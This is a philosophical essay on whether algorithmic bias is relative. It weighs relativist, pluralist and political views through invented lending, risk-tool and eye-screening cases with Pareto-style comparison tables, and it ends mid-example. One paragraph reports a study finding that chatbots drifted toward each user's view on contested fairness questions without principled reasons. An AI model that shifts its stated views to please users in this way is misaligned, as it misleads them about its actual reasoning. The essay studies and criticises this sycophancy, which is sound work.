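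Some of these norms concern how a system works and others concern its results. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates the difference with a philosopher who asks ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of their own work. The process might be unbiased and still produce a description that greatly exaggerates the work's importance. In the bank's case, the defender appeals to a process norm, that applicants should be scored by risk, while the critic appeals to an outcome norm, that the bank should not deepen an inequality that injustice created.

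Kelly accepts that his account is not quite a definition. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias* describes a basketball referee who always penalizes the attacking player when the rules blame the defender, and does so equally to both teams. The referee systematically departs from the rules but seems incompetent rather than biased. This counterexample matters little for algorithms, where the complaint is nearly always that one group does worse than another.

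Kelly's account doesn't support relativism. The norms it appeals to have to be genuine, and a norm isn't genuine just because people accept it. If every driver in a town refused Black women, refusing them would be the local convention, but the drivers would still be biased. So the account explains why people who disagree about norms will also disagree about bias, but it leaves open the possibility that one side is wrong.

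### Is there an independent standard?

The argument therefore depends heavily on its premise that no independent standard exists. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, come close to this premise when they argue that nobody can build a test of how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark combines a dataset with a metric so researchers can compare models on a task. A benchmark for ethics would need correct answers to moral questions, and LaCroix and Luccioni think researchers have looked for those answers in the wrong places.

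Some researchers have used moral dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. A utilitarian would act in both cases, while a Kantian would at least refuse to push. Philosophers designed these cases to bring out such conflicts, so the cases have no right answer.

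Other researchers have used public opinion. In the Moral Machine, an online game, people said whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A car that followed the average answer would reflect what people say they prefer, which might not be right.

LaCroix and Luccioni then ask whether moral questions have right answers. Moral realists think moral claims report facts. Emotivists think they express feelings, and error theorists think they are all false because there are no objective values. LaCroix and Luccioni say that anyone who builds an ethics benchmark takes realism for granted, although philosophers dispute it. They don't say realism is false, and they add that benchmarking would fail even if it were true, because the world contains endless rare situations and no dataset can cover them all.

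LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that researchers should talk about values instead of ethics. They write that values are "unambiguously relative", so anyone who mentions them has to say what they are and whose they are. Even if utilitarianism turned out to be correct, people would still have to ask whose utility counts. In an analysis they cite of 100 highly cited machine learning papers, 87% treated performance as a value and 79% had authors with ties to corporations. They would like researchers to say that a model aligns with a stated set of values in a stated context, rather than call it ethical.

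No one denies that values are relative in the sense that somebody holds them, but realists and their opponents disagree about whether a value is correct only relative to the person who holds it. LaCroix and Luccioni decline to take a side. They give a good reason to ask whose values a model reflects, but they don't establish relativism. The problem of rare situations means only that no benchmark can certify that a model will always behave well. A test can still show that a model behaves badly in the cases it covers.

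Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, objects to fixed standards for a different reason. People who talk of fixing a biased dataset assume that the data deviate from a single correct description of reality, and they often take the status quo to be correct. Birhane calls bias, fairness and justice "moving targets" because what a society considers fair changes over time and with context. Birhane and Cummins (2019), in *Algorithmic Injustices*, had already proposed leaving the definitions of these terms partially open so that people can revise them as circumstances change.

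Birhane says that this view, relational ethics, is "not a call to relativism", although it sounds like one. The name reflects its starting point, which is people's relationships and circumstances instead of abstract principles. Birhane asks developers to begin with the people a system harms most, arguing that their experience makes them better at recognizing injustice. That advice makes sense only if there is some injustice to recognize. A person can believe that a standard changed because people learned something, without believing that the old standard was correct in its day. Birhane and Cummins also describe technical fixes as necessary, but warn that these fixes can hide bias without removing it.

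### Models without a point of view

The relativist's case seems stronger for language models. Poibeau argues in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models* that there is no neutral model to measure the others against. These models learn from enormous collections of text full of opinions, tastes and preferences. Removing all bias would require an objective description of the world without these, which nobody has. A link between gender and occupation that seems obviously biased to people in one country may not seem so to people elsewhere. Poibeau concludes that debiasing also reflects a point of view.

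Poibeau is probably right that no language model is neutral, but developers can correct bias without a neutral model to aim at. A risk tool that makes half as many errors of each kind in each group is better than the one it replaces, even if nobody can describe the ideal tool. Poibeau also says recognizing the lack of a norm "does not mean that nothing should be done". He distinguishes biases that cross legal and ethical limits, which developers should eliminate, from those that reflect opinion, which they might only reduce. He also wants them to filter a public chatbot differently from a professional writing tool.

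Every model has to be biased in one sense. A learning program needs assumptions to get from past cases to new ones, and computer scientists call these assumptions inductive biases. Johnson compares them to the human visual system's assumption that light comes from above, which lets people see depth in a shaded picture. Johnson argues that all biases have this function of settling what the evidence leaves open, and that some are harmless or useful. Other philosophers dislike this way of talking, and Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a non-pejorative sense of "bias". A program's need for some assumptions is no reason to keep a particular one, such as the assumption that women are bad at mathematics.

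Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, takes the challenge further by arguing that a system's categories impose a worldview before anyone chooses a value or a fairness measure. A street may be a place of memory, commerce, refuge or danger to different people. A model that scores streets as "safe" or "inclusive" fixes what those words mean and what counts as evidence for them. Mushkani calls this "ontological flattening" when four conditions hold:

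- The original concept depends on context, or people dispute it.
- The system fixes the concept as a narrow category or measurement.
- Disagreement and uncertainty disappear or get treated as noise.
- The people affected have no real way to challenge the category.

One of Mushkani's examples is a project in which residents helped train an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. They proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. Participants then compared pairs of images 37,710 times, and the researchers used majority votes to turn the comparisons into training targets. People preferred the retrained model's pictures more often than the original's, but they often chose neither. A neutral answer might mean that the pictures were equally good, that they showed too little to judge, or that the question made no sense, but a majority vote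 doesn't preserve these differences.

The same worry applies to corrections. A bank that equalizes lending between the majority and group B has to decide who belongs to group B, and some applicants may reject the division. But Mushkani accepts simplification if the system has a limited purpose, its developers document their reasons and keep a record of dissent, and the people affected can appeal or get the categories revised. The worry is a reason to give people a say over a system, but not to leave the existing categories in place, since nobody consulted them about those either.

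### Whether a system can be neutral

A company might accept all this and still say its own system is neutral because the system only does its job. Phillips-Brown (2023) examines this defense in *Algorithmic neutrality*, and counts a system as neutral only if its results don't depend on "external" values, meaning any values other than the system's aim. The aim is what that kind of system is for, which may differ from what its owner wants. For example, a search engine's aim is relevance, even when the company that runs it wants profit.

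Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form, and also discusses an obscure storm and forest fires. Another briefly covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The first page is more informative, but the second covers a better-known storm and a kind of disaster more similar to hurricanes. Relevance includes all these qualities, but the idea of relevance doesn't determine how much each should count. Someone has to decide that, so the ranking depends partly on something other than relevance.

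Choosing at random doesn't help, because someone must decide what to randomize over. Suppose a newspaper can interview only one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If each candidate has an equal chance, the interview goes to a Republican two times out of three. If each party has an equal chance, each Democrat has a 1 in 4 chance and each Republican only 1 in 8. The newspaper therefore has to choose whether to be neutral between candidates or between parties.

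Phillips-Brown distinguishes two ways external values can affect search results. They override the aim if they put a worse result above a better one. The European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for unfairly favoring its own shopping service over competitors. If Google's pages were less relevant than theirs, its financial interests overrode relevance. Values supplement the aim if they settle a ranking it leaves open, as with the two hurricane pages. A search engine can avoid overriding relevance, but it must still use external values to rank pages when relevance doesn't settle their order.

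Many other systems have aims that leave something open. Qualification for a job has several parts, so an algorithm that ranks applicants must weigh them somehow. A tool that labels children in foster care "high risk" if they return home needs a threshold, and "high" could mean 10% or 50%. A bail algorithm that combines the risk of a new crime with the risk of missing a court date has to weigh one against the other. The invented bank aims to lend to people who are likely enough to repay, which leaves the cut-off open. It lends to 40% of group B if the cut-off is 50%, and to everybody if it is 35%.

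Although values affect nearly every system, Phillips-Brown does not side with the relativist but concludes that neutrality is neither good nor bad in itself. A search engine should refuse to show child abuse images, for example, even though doing so overrides relevance. It matters which values affect the results and whether they override or supplement the system's aim. People can reasonably complain about which value supplements that aim, though it is pointless to complain that some value does.

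An example from Phillips-Brown suggests how to assess such a complaint. Suppose a search engine gives a lot of weight to how well known a topic is, and pages about a small political party rank lower as a result. The party has grounds to complain, because the engine could just as well have given fame less weight. It would not have the same complaint if its pages were less relevant under every weighting. We can tell these cases apart without having a perfectly unbiased ranking.

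This test takes the system's aim as given, so it doesn't settle the bank dispute. If the aim is to predict repayment, members of group B with weak files resemble the second party, because any accurate method will give them low scores. The bank's critic objects to letting that aim alone decide who gets loans. Phillips-Brown acknowledges that an aim may itself favor some groups but treats this as a separate question.

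### Does disagreement support relativism?

Disagreement alone doesn't establish relativism. People once disagreed about whether the sun goes around the earth, but that doesn't mean the answer depended on their framework. A relativist can reply that evidence eventually ended that dispute, whereas the two people arguing about the bank already agree on the evidence. If they still disagree when they know all the facts, perhaps there is no further fact to discover.

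That inference is reasonable but weak, because relativism isn't the only explanation. A monist will say that one of the two people is morally mistaken, and pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin hold that human goods can be real and still conflict. The inference also applies to relativism itself. Philosophers who know the same arguments and evidence still disagree about relativism, so by the same reasoning it would be true only relative to a framework. A relativist could limit the inference to moral claims, but would then need some reason besides lasting disagreement to treat those claims differently.

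Relativism also makes it harder to see what the two people disagree about. If "biased" means "biased by my standards", both are telling the truth and neither contradicts the other. The relativist's best answer is that they disagree about what to do. One wants the bank to change its algorithm, the other doesn't, and the bank can't satisfy them both. This is plausible, but it means the bank has to act on somebody's standards whatever it decides.

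### Leaving a model as trained

Running the uncorrected model also imposes someone's values, although the argument for inaction treats that model as the natural state of affairs and only the correction as something people impose. The bank's developers chose which outcome to predict and which records to use, and the bank chose a cut-off. Members of group B have to live with those choices whether or not they share the bank's values. *Five views on the foundations of data science* describes Birhane's position that not looking for bias, or simply modeling the patterns in the data, reflects values just as trying to build an unbiased algorithm does. If nobody may apply a norm to people who reject it, the bank may not run its original algorithm either.

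A relativist might answer that there is a moral difference between doing something and allowing it. On this view, a developer who leaves a model alone merely passes on patterns that society produced, while one who corrects it adds their own values. This is somewhat plausible for an outsider who had no part in building or using the model, but much less so for a bank, which does something to an applicant when it turns them down. Many utilitarians also think the difference between doing and allowing doesn't matter in itself, so a relativist who relies on it is applying a norm to people who reject it.

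The relativist could instead accept that nobody may use the algorithm, corrected or not. But a loan officer who replaced it would also apply norms that some applicants reject, and so would a bank that stopped lending. If no option meets the relativist's requirement, the requirement can't be a reason to prefer the uncorrected algorithm.

### Applying relativism evenly

The relativist makes a moral claim in saying that nobody may impose on others a norm that is correct only relative to the imposer's own framework. If that claim holds for everyone, at least one moral claim isn't relative, and the relativist has to explain why a norm against racial discrimination couldn't also hold for everyone. If it holds only in some frameworks, a regulator whose framework permits imposing corrections does nothing wrong by that framework's standards. The relativist can still disapprove of the regulator, but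 only by the standards of the relativist's own framework, just as the bank's critic disapproves of the bank.

One reply is that the regulator probably accepts a norm of toleration, because most people in liberal societies do. But most people in those societies also accept a norm against racial discrimination, so toleration has to be weighed against other shared values and won't always outweigh them.

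Another reply replaces the moral claim with the prediction that corrections based on values people reject will fail because people will resist them. That may happen in some cases, but we can't work out how often from relativism. We would have to look at what happened when people corrected real systems.

### Correcting by shared standards

A relativist can even support some corrections. The philosopher David Velleman writes in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* that a relativist must claim that a community's mores can be fundamental norms, which don't derive from anything more basic. On this view, an act can be wrong for members of a community even if it isn't wrong for everyone. If a community rejects racial discrimination, its members can condemn an algorithm that refuses Black women as the Uber driver did. They can also require its owner to change it, since the owner belongs to the community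 and is subject to the same norm.

Some corrections need even less agreement. A bank that wants to predict repayment already has a reason to correct mistaken repayment records. Developers can also use LaCroix and Luccioni's way of reporting values to report failures, by saying that a model does not meet a stated standard in a stated context. People who share the standard then have a reason to correct the model. LaCroix and Luccioni favor compulsory disclosure rules and ethical review for AI research, which some researchers would presumably resist.

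The relativist has two good replies. First, agreement may be only verbal. The bank's defender and its critic both oppose discrimination but disagree about whether the bank is discriminating. Second, it may be hard to say which community's standards count. A language model can have users in a hundred countries, and what passes for a society's shared standard may be the standard of its most powerful members. These replies leave the bank dispute open, but they don't rule out correcting an algorithm that copies the Uber driver, at least where the people who run it and the people it affects both reject what the driver did.

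Relying on shared standards also creates a problem for the relativist. If nearly everyone in a country, including many members of group B, thought that banks should refuse group B applicants regardless of their files, the shared standard would support the refusals. A relativist could still point out that the practice conflicted with other local norms, such as honest dealing or rewarding thrift, as reformers often do. But if no local norm conflicted with the practice, the relativist could not say that the banks were treating group B wrongly by any standard that applied to them.

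## The pluralist view: agreement on some harms without agreement on fairness

Pluralists like Isaiah Berlin think that some values hold whether or not a community recognizes them. So if nearly everyone in a country thought that banks should refuse members of group B whatever was in their files, a pluralist could still say that the refusals were wrong. Pluralists also think that these values conflict, so they don't expect everyone to settle on one measure of fairness. On their view, people can agree that a system does harm, and correct it, while disagreeing about what would make it fair.

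### Berlin on plural values

Critics repeatedly called Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas, a relativist. He denied this in a passage reprinted in Shunya's *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007). A relativist, he says, treats the choice between kindness and concentration camps as a matter of taste, like taking coffee with or without milk. Berlin thinks people pursue many different values, but the number they can pursue while keeping their human character is finite, "let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26". These values lie within what scholars of Berlin call a common human horizon, so someone who doesn't live by one of them can still understand why another person does.

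Berlin rejected two kinds of relativism. The first holds that no judgment is objectively true. He thought this was self-contradictory, since anyone who asserts it presents it as true. The second holds that outsiders cannot understand a culture's values, but Berlin thought people can understand the values of even a distant society.

People's values can conflict even when they understand one another's. Berlin (1988), in *On the pursuit of the ideal*, argued that things worth wanting for their own sake can clash, so that choosing one means losing some of another. He thought the first public duty was to avoid extremes of suffering, a goal people can share without agreeing on an ideal society. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, stress that such clashes occur within one person as well as between groups. A loan officer may want both to treat applicants of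 equal risk equally and to avoid deepening a disadvantage that injustice produced. These aims can conflict even if everyone else at the bank agrees.

### Sen on removing clear injustices

Berlin gives no method for comparing two imperfect arrangements. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen offers part of one in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). In *The Aim of a Theory of Justice*, Boot (2011) quotes Sen's remark that people are moved by "clearly remediable injustices around us which we want to eliminate". Sen's examples include Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who set out to remove particular injustices without expecting to create a perfectly just world.

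Sen's main target is John Rawls, who worked out principles for a just society. Sen argues that a theory of perfect justice is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing real societies. It isn't necessary because we can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing that Everest is the tallest. Nor is it sufficient, since knowing that the Mona Lisa is the best painting in the world doesn't help us rank a Picasso against a Van Gogh. Kamm adds in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen accepts incomplete rankings, so we may be able to answer some questions about which arrangement is more just without being able to answer them all.

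### When one system is better than another

We can make this idea precise for algorithms. One system is better than another if every standard in play says so. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, gives a slightly looser version from optimization theory. A system x "dominates" a system y if two conditions hold:

1. x is no worse than y on every standard.
2. x is strictly better than y on at least one.

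Suppose a county compares its current risk tool with two replacements on three standards, and lower is better on each. The false positive gap is the difference between two groups' false positive rates. The calibration gap is the difference between the groups in how often people with the same score reoffend. The last column counts all wrong predictions, both false positives and false negatives.

| | False positive gap | Calibration gap | Errors per 1,000 people |
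|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 20 points | 6 points | 300 |
| Option one | 12 points | 4 points | 280 |
| Option two | 4 points | 9 points | 290 |

Option one beats the current system on all three standards. Option two has a smaller false positive gap than the current system and makes fewer errors, but its calibration gap is larger. It also has a smaller false positive gap than option one, but does worse on the other two standards. So option one is better than the current system by these standards, but they don't establish whether option two is better or worse than either.

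The ranking is only partial because the standards don't determine where option two belongs. Option two isn't tied with the others. If it were exactly as good as both the current system and option one, those two would be as good as each other, and they aren't.

Someone willing to weigh the standards can complete it. If they count each point of false positive gap as 1 and each error per 1,000 as 0.1, the totals depend on how much they count each point of calibration gap.

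| Weight on a point of calibration gap | Current system | Option one | Option two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 44 | 42 |
| 2 | 62 | 48 | 51 |
| 10 | 110 | 80 | 123 |

The lowest total is best. Option two is best in the first row and worst in the third. Option one beats the current system in every row, and would with any positive weights. If the county keeps its current tool because people can't agree on the best replacement, it keeps a tool that everyone thinks is worse than option one, including those who prefer option two.

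The county would have to check that the differences are real. In a test on 1,000 people, chance would typically shift a count of 300 errors by about 14, so a drop to 280 might mean little. The county would need a much larger test before saying that option one makes fewer errors.

### Agreeing on a result for different reasons

People can accept option one for different reasons. Someone who agrees with Hedden that calibration is the only measure fairness requires will like its smaller calibration gap. ProPublica's reporters could point to its smaller gap in false positives. A sheriff who cares about neither gap might prefer it because it makes fewer errors.

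Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". People accept a result, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without agreeing on the deeper principle. For example, people support laws protecting endangered species for different reasons. Some think humans have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope an obscure species will yield a medicine.

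Sunstein distinguishes such cases from those in which people agree on a principle but not on what it requires. Many people, for instance, favor racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. The two sides in the dispute over the invented bank also share a principle but disagree about what it requires. Getting them to sign a statement against discrimination would achieve little, but asking them about a particular change to the algorithm might reveal something they both accept.

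Busy officials can agree on a result without first settling a philosophical question, and they can revise the agreement as they learn more. The losing side also gives up less. In Sunstein's words, losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has declared their whole theory wrong. If the county chose option one, people who wanted option two could still argue that false positives matter most.

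One of Sunstein's examples shows that this can be both useful and risky. The seven members of the US Sentencing Commission had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to base punishment on what offenders deserved, but the members disagreed on how to rank crimes. Others favored deterrence, but there was no evidence linking detailed differences in punishment to crime prevention. The commission based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences and gave modest reasons where it departed from them.

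Sunstein admits that the commission may have carried over ignorance or prejudice from those sentences. A developer who trains a model on past decisions takes the same risk. Everyone may accept "follow past practice" for their own reasons and still end up with a biased system, so agreement on a result doesn't show that the result is good. The partial ranking is more demanding because it requires an improvement on each stated standard.

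It is also more restrictive. Everyone in the county might accept option two if they all thought that cutting the false positive gap by 16 points was worth widening the calibration gap by 3 points. That would be an incompletely theorized agreement, even though option two doesn't dominate the current system.

### What optimization can choose

A computer can search for options like these, but it can't decide how much each standard should count. An option is "Pareto optimal" if no available option dominates it, and the set of such options is the Pareto frontier. If the county has only these three systems to choose from, both replacements are on the frontier and the current tool isn't. According to Watson and colleagues, nobody can identify the best point on a frontier without considering the context. They quote the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who argue that a model off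 the frontier is a bad model. A model on the frontier implies some numerical weighting of error against unfairness, even if nobody wrote the weights down.

Champion compares two ways to search. In a "biased" search, the developer sets priorities that steer the program toward one option (the term does not refer to bias against groups). An "unbiased" search maps the frontier first, and the priorities are used only to pick a point on it. Liu and Vicente tried both on US income data, aiming to predict salaries accurately and reduce disparities. In some regions, the unbiased search found better trade-offs for gender disparities, and the biased search found better ones for racial disparities. Since both methods find good options, Champion argues that developers must choose between them on other grounds. A biased search is quicker if they want a single answer, while an unbiased search gives them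 finer control and adapts more easily to new data.

For people who disagree about weights, a map of the frontier seems better, because it lets them see what they would give up with each choice before anyone commits to it. Champion mentions looking for a "knee" as a way to pick a point when nobody can state a preference. A knee is where a small further gain on one goal starts to require a large loss on another. It is a sensible place to start a discussion, but it isn't neutral, because its position can depend on the units. Counting errors per 100 people instead of per 1,000 could move it.

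Champion also suggests a moral reason to avoid dominated models. We may owe it to people to protect them from a loss of accuracy that serves no other goal. If the county keeps its current tool instead of adopting option one, it makes 20 more errors per 1,000 people without doing any better on the other two standards.

### Who draws up the list?

Someone had to choose the county's three standards, and Boot thinks Sen's argument fails at this step. To rank two mountains, we need to know what we are ranking them by. Mont Blanc is higher than the Matterhorn, but the Matterhorn may be harder to climb. Justice also involves several criteria that can conflict. If one person has fewer resources and another has less welfare, we can't say who is worse off until we know how much each criterion counts. Boot concludes that comparing societies requires a set of criteria and an order among them, which a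 theory like Rawls's supplies.

Boot is right that we need criteria, but we can judge option one better than the current system without ranking those criteria. Boot accepts that all reasonable theories condemn some flagrant injustices, and that nobody therefore needs a particular theory to recognize them. Boot's objection is much stronger against anyone who claims to know, without a theory, whether option two is better than option one.

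Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) gives another reason to want an account of ideal justice. Reaching a more just society in the long run might require sacrifices from one generation, and we can't decide whether to make them just by comparing today's options. Software raises a milder version of this problem. A county that adopts option one might lose interest in Green's proposal to stop detaining people for minor charges, so a small improvement now could delay a larger one. The county could avoid this by comparing Green's proposal with its other options, but only if somebody thinks of it.

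*Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (Michelson, 2023) proposes one way to choose the standards. Researchers should start with the domain, such as bail, hiring or lending, then list the harms that can arise there, and only then choose a measure for each harm. A bank and an employer may use the same kind of classifier but need different measures. Michelson follows Berlin in denying that there is a "slide rule" for weighing one value against another.

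Michelson applies this to pricing algorithms, which might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between sellers. High prices can harm every customer, so a measure that only compares groups could miss the harm altogether. Economists measure it by comparing the average profit per firm with what firms would earn under competition and under full collusion:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (collusive profit − competitive profit)

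If each firm would earn 10 under competition and 30 under full collusion, and actually earns 24, the measure is (24 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.7. A value of 0 means a competitive market, and 1 means monopoly prices. The example shows why it helps to name the harm before choosing the statistic, but Michelson admits to having no systematic way to list the harms in a domain.

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, worry more about leaving standards out. They present pluralism as an alternative to both relativism and absolutism, and treat each fairness measure as one group's understanding of fairness. A developer who optimizes only predictive value and false negatives therefore ignores people who care about false positives. Dai and Xiao recommend keeping measures that contradict each other, setting a tolerance for each, and publishing a "Metric Provenance Sheet" that explains whose values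 each measure reflects. They also see a practical benefit, because a model trained toward a single number often exploits quirks of the data, and conflicting targets make that harder.

The practical argument supports using several measures even if one of them is the right measure of fairness. The moral argument is weaker, since the existence of a formula doesn't show that any group holds the value behind it. Setting tolerances also doesn't avoid the dispute. If the county allows a false positive gap of 15 points, a calibration gap of 5 and 290 errors, only option one passes. If it instead allows a false positive gap of 5 points and a calibration gap of 10, only option two passes.

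So the list of standards is a moral choice, and pluralists should admit it. But people who disagree with it can add their own standards and check whether option one still wins. If it keeps winning, the result doesn't depend much on who wrote the first list.

### Disagreement hidden in a standard

Even a simple standard like the number of errors can hide a disagreement. Suppose ten people label each post in a dataset as hate speech or not, and the developer keeps the majority's answer. A post with a 6–4 vote gets the same label as one with a 10–0 vote. Anyone who counts errors against these labels assumes that the four people in the minority were wrong.

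In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) use the term "perspectival homogenization" for cases where some part of a system's development excludes or dilutes relevant disagreement. They connect it with models that are too quick to label posts in African American English as toxic, and others that fail to recognize homophobic posts as hate speech.

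Fazelpour and Fleisher argue for preserving disagreement mainly because it improves accuracy. People with different experiences notice different things, and members of a group that receives abuse may recognize insults that others miss. People who expect to be challenged also prepare better arguments. And a developer who knows that the annotators split 6–4 should be less confident in the label. These reasons apply even where there is a correct answer, as when doctors disagree about clinical data, so Fazelpour and Fleisher reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks.

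They don't think every disagreement is valuable. Diversity helps little with routine tasks, and belonging to a group doesn't guarantee special insight into that group's situation. On their account, people gain that insight by reflecting on oppression and resisting it, which outsiders can also do. This is plausible, but someone then has to judge which disagreements are relevant.

A developer who preserved the disagreement could count errors separately against the majority's labels and the minority's. If a new system made fewer errors on both counts, it would have improved by both sides' standards. But replacing one standard with two makes it harder for any system to do better on every standard.

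### More standards, less agreement

The more standards people add, the fewer pairs of systems they can rank. Suppose two systems are equally likely to do better on each standard, and the results on different standards are independent. With k standards, the chance that either system beats the other on all of them is 2 × (1/2)^k. This is 1 in 4 for three standards and 1 in 1,024 for eleven. With the 20 measures that Bian and You list, it is about 1 in 524,000. Subgroups add more standards because, as Champion notes, closing a gap for one group can make another worse off.

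Adding a single standard can overturn a ranking. Suppose the county also considers the gap between groups in the share of people flagged, and this gap is 10 points under the current system but 14 under option one. Option one then no longer dominates the current system. Anyone who wants to block a change can therefore look for one standard on which it makes things worse.

This problem is serious, but less so than the calculation implies. Real standards are often related, since a more accurate tool may make fewer errors of several kinds in several groups at once. Developers also look for systems that improve on the current one, rather than picking pairs at random, and they have sometimes found such systems without giving up much. Michelson's procedure also helps by excluding measures that don't correspond to any harm in the domain.

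Being unable to rank two systems also isn't a reason to keep the older one. The person who found the extra standard has defeated one argument for the change but hasn't shown that the change would be wrong.

The objection still holds where a correction involves a real trade-off. People with many different standards will agree on few such corrections, and better engineering will only sometimes avoid the trade-off. The objection matters much less when a system is so bad that an available replacement is better in almost every respect.

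### Does pluralism become relativism?

The political philosopher Leo Strauss criticized Berlin as a relativist, and John Gray and John Kekes have argued that value pluralism undermines the claim that liberal values are universal. A similar worry applies to the county. If nothing determines how much calibration matters compared with false positives, two people who weigh them differently can disagree about whether option one or option two seems best, and neither is mistaken.

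A pluralist can accept this about the weights without becoming a relativist about everything. Nobody who cares only about these three standards, however they weigh them, can consistently prefer the current system to option one. The pluralist can also say that some standards don't belong on the list. Suppose a bank's owner counted each refusal of a group B applicant as a benefit. A relativist would have to treat this as one more framework. Berlin would reject it, as he rejects the idea that a preference for concentration camps is just a difference in taste.

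Berlin's view needs more support than he gives it. If the common human horizon only describes what people happen to value, the bank's owner can reply that having unusual values doesn't make someone wrong. If it describes what people ought to value, the pluralist has to defend it by moral argument. So pluralism can avoid relativism, but not because of the number of values.

Watson and colleagues want an approach to AI ethics that is "relational, not relativist". They would judge a system by its purpose and the available alternatives, and let the people involved decide which goals come first and how much error to tolerate. As an example, they cite work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on housing vouchers and school funding. Without an algorithm, such programs often rely on crude categories that treat people with different levels of need alike, so an imperfect algorithm might still be an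 improvement.

How much harm a false positive does depends on what the score leads to. This is true whoever is judging, so it isn't relativism. But Watson and colleagues also describe what counts as morally acceptable as "a revisable cultural inheritance", which is closer to relativism. They could avoid relativism by holding that some revisions are improvements, but they would then need to explain what makes a revision an improvement, other than that the culture came to accept it.

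*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes how a chatbot can appear pluralist while treating values as matters of taste. If it agrees with whatever each user thinks about fairness, it expresses many views across its conversations, but each user hears only their own. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both since superseded, tended to move toward the user's view on contested questions and did poorly at giving principled reasons for the change. Vishwarupe and colleagues think pluralism in Berlin's sense requires the disagreement to stay visible. They acknowledge that deciding which reasons count as principled also requires a standard.

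### Is the shared minimum too thin?

An engineer might accept all this and still not know what to build. Outlook India's *‘Doing’ Justice*, a review of Sen's book, doubts that an approach so open to different weights could settle disputes about justice. Sen leaves much of the task of settling them to democratic discussion. *On Sen on comparative justice* argues that if values are plural in the way Sen suggests, justice is only one value among many. The engineer's list should then also include values such as privacy and cost, so even fewer systems will dominate others.

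An engineer can still use the partial ranking to rule out dominated systems. It also gives a reason to report results on each standard separately, since a single combined score hides the weights. Finally, it helps the engineer recognize choices that need input from others. Choosing between option one and option two, for example, means deciding how much false positives matter compared with calibration, which isn't a technical decision.

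People can also extend the ranking without agreeing on exact weights. Boot quotes Rawls's remark that if people's intuitive priorities are similar, it doesn't matter in practice that they can't state the principles behind them. With the weights used earlier for false positives and errors, option two beats option one whenever a point of calibration gap counts for less than 1.4 points of false positive gap. If one person puts the figure at 0.5 and another at 1.2, they disagree about fairness but should both choose option two. Option two also beats the current system for anyone who puts the figure below about 5.7, so people with quite different priorities could agree to switch to it, even though it makes calibration worse.

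The shared minimum therefore covers more than it first appears to, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the bank. Lending to 80% of group B would close the lending gap but add defaults, so it doesn't dominate the bank's current policy. The two people who disagree about the bank may also weigh a default against a wider wealth gap so differently that any range including both their weights would leave the choice of policy unsettled.

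## The political view: corrections must be justified to those who disagree

The two people who disagree about the bank may never agree on how much a default matters compared with a wider wealth gap, but the bank still has to decide whom to lend to. Political philosophers ask who may make such decisions when reasonable people disagree. Some would let a critic insist on a correction only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Others would leave the choice to a democratic procedure and accept the result if the procedure was fair.

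### Demands that nobody could reasonably reject

Muralidharan and colleagues want to limit demands. Their argument, which the journal *Bioethics* published in November 2025, has four steps:

1. To call an algorithm biased in the normative sense is to demand that somebody improve it, stop using it for everyone or compensate the people it harmed.
2. A moral demand backed by power is permissible only if no one could reasonably disagree with it.
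3. The usual definitions of algorithmic bias assume that inequality is unjust in itself, and that any action that adds to an injustice is wrong.
4. People can reasonably disagree with both assumptions.

They conclude that it is wrong to impose these definitions on people who reject them.

Power here includes not just law but also official guidelines, ethics committee rulings, protests and social media campaigns. On this view, someone who corners a technology executive in a restaurant and harangues her about her company's algorithm is being authoritarian if people could reasonably disagree about whether the algorithm is biased. But an executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to release isn't imposing her will on anyone, and neither are philosophers arguing in a classroom.

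The second step rests on an idea about respect. If someone rejects a demand only because they reasoned badly or lacked evidence, the person making it is reminding them of reasons they already have. But if they reasoned as well as that person, from equally good evidence, the demand only imposes one person's will on another. For much the same reason, most people think it wrong to force others to keep the Sabbath.

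Disagreement counts as reasonable only if both people are rational and adequately motivated to do what is right, have equally good evidence, and still disagree after reasoning flawlessly. Much real disagreement fails this test. Muralidharan and colleagues think that opposition to teaching evolution, or to some vaccine mandates, must involve a mistake or missing evidence. So a company can't block a correction just by finding somebody who objects to it.

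Muralidharan and colleagues give two grounds for doubting that equality matters in itself. Utilitarians count everyone's well-being equally but care only about the total, so people can believe in equal moral worth without being egalitarians. Egalitarianism also implies that there is something good about making the better-off worse off even when this helps nobody, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection. They think these points show that a reasonable person could reject egalitarianism, not that it is false.

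### The eye-disease example

Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can cause blindness. Suppose human graders catch 90% of the cases that need a specialist. A hospital considers an algorithm that catches 97% of cases among members of an ethnic group, M, and 100% among everyone else. Both groups benefit, but the algorithm introduces a 3-point gap between them. In another version, the algorithm catches only 89% of cases in M and still 100% among everyone else.

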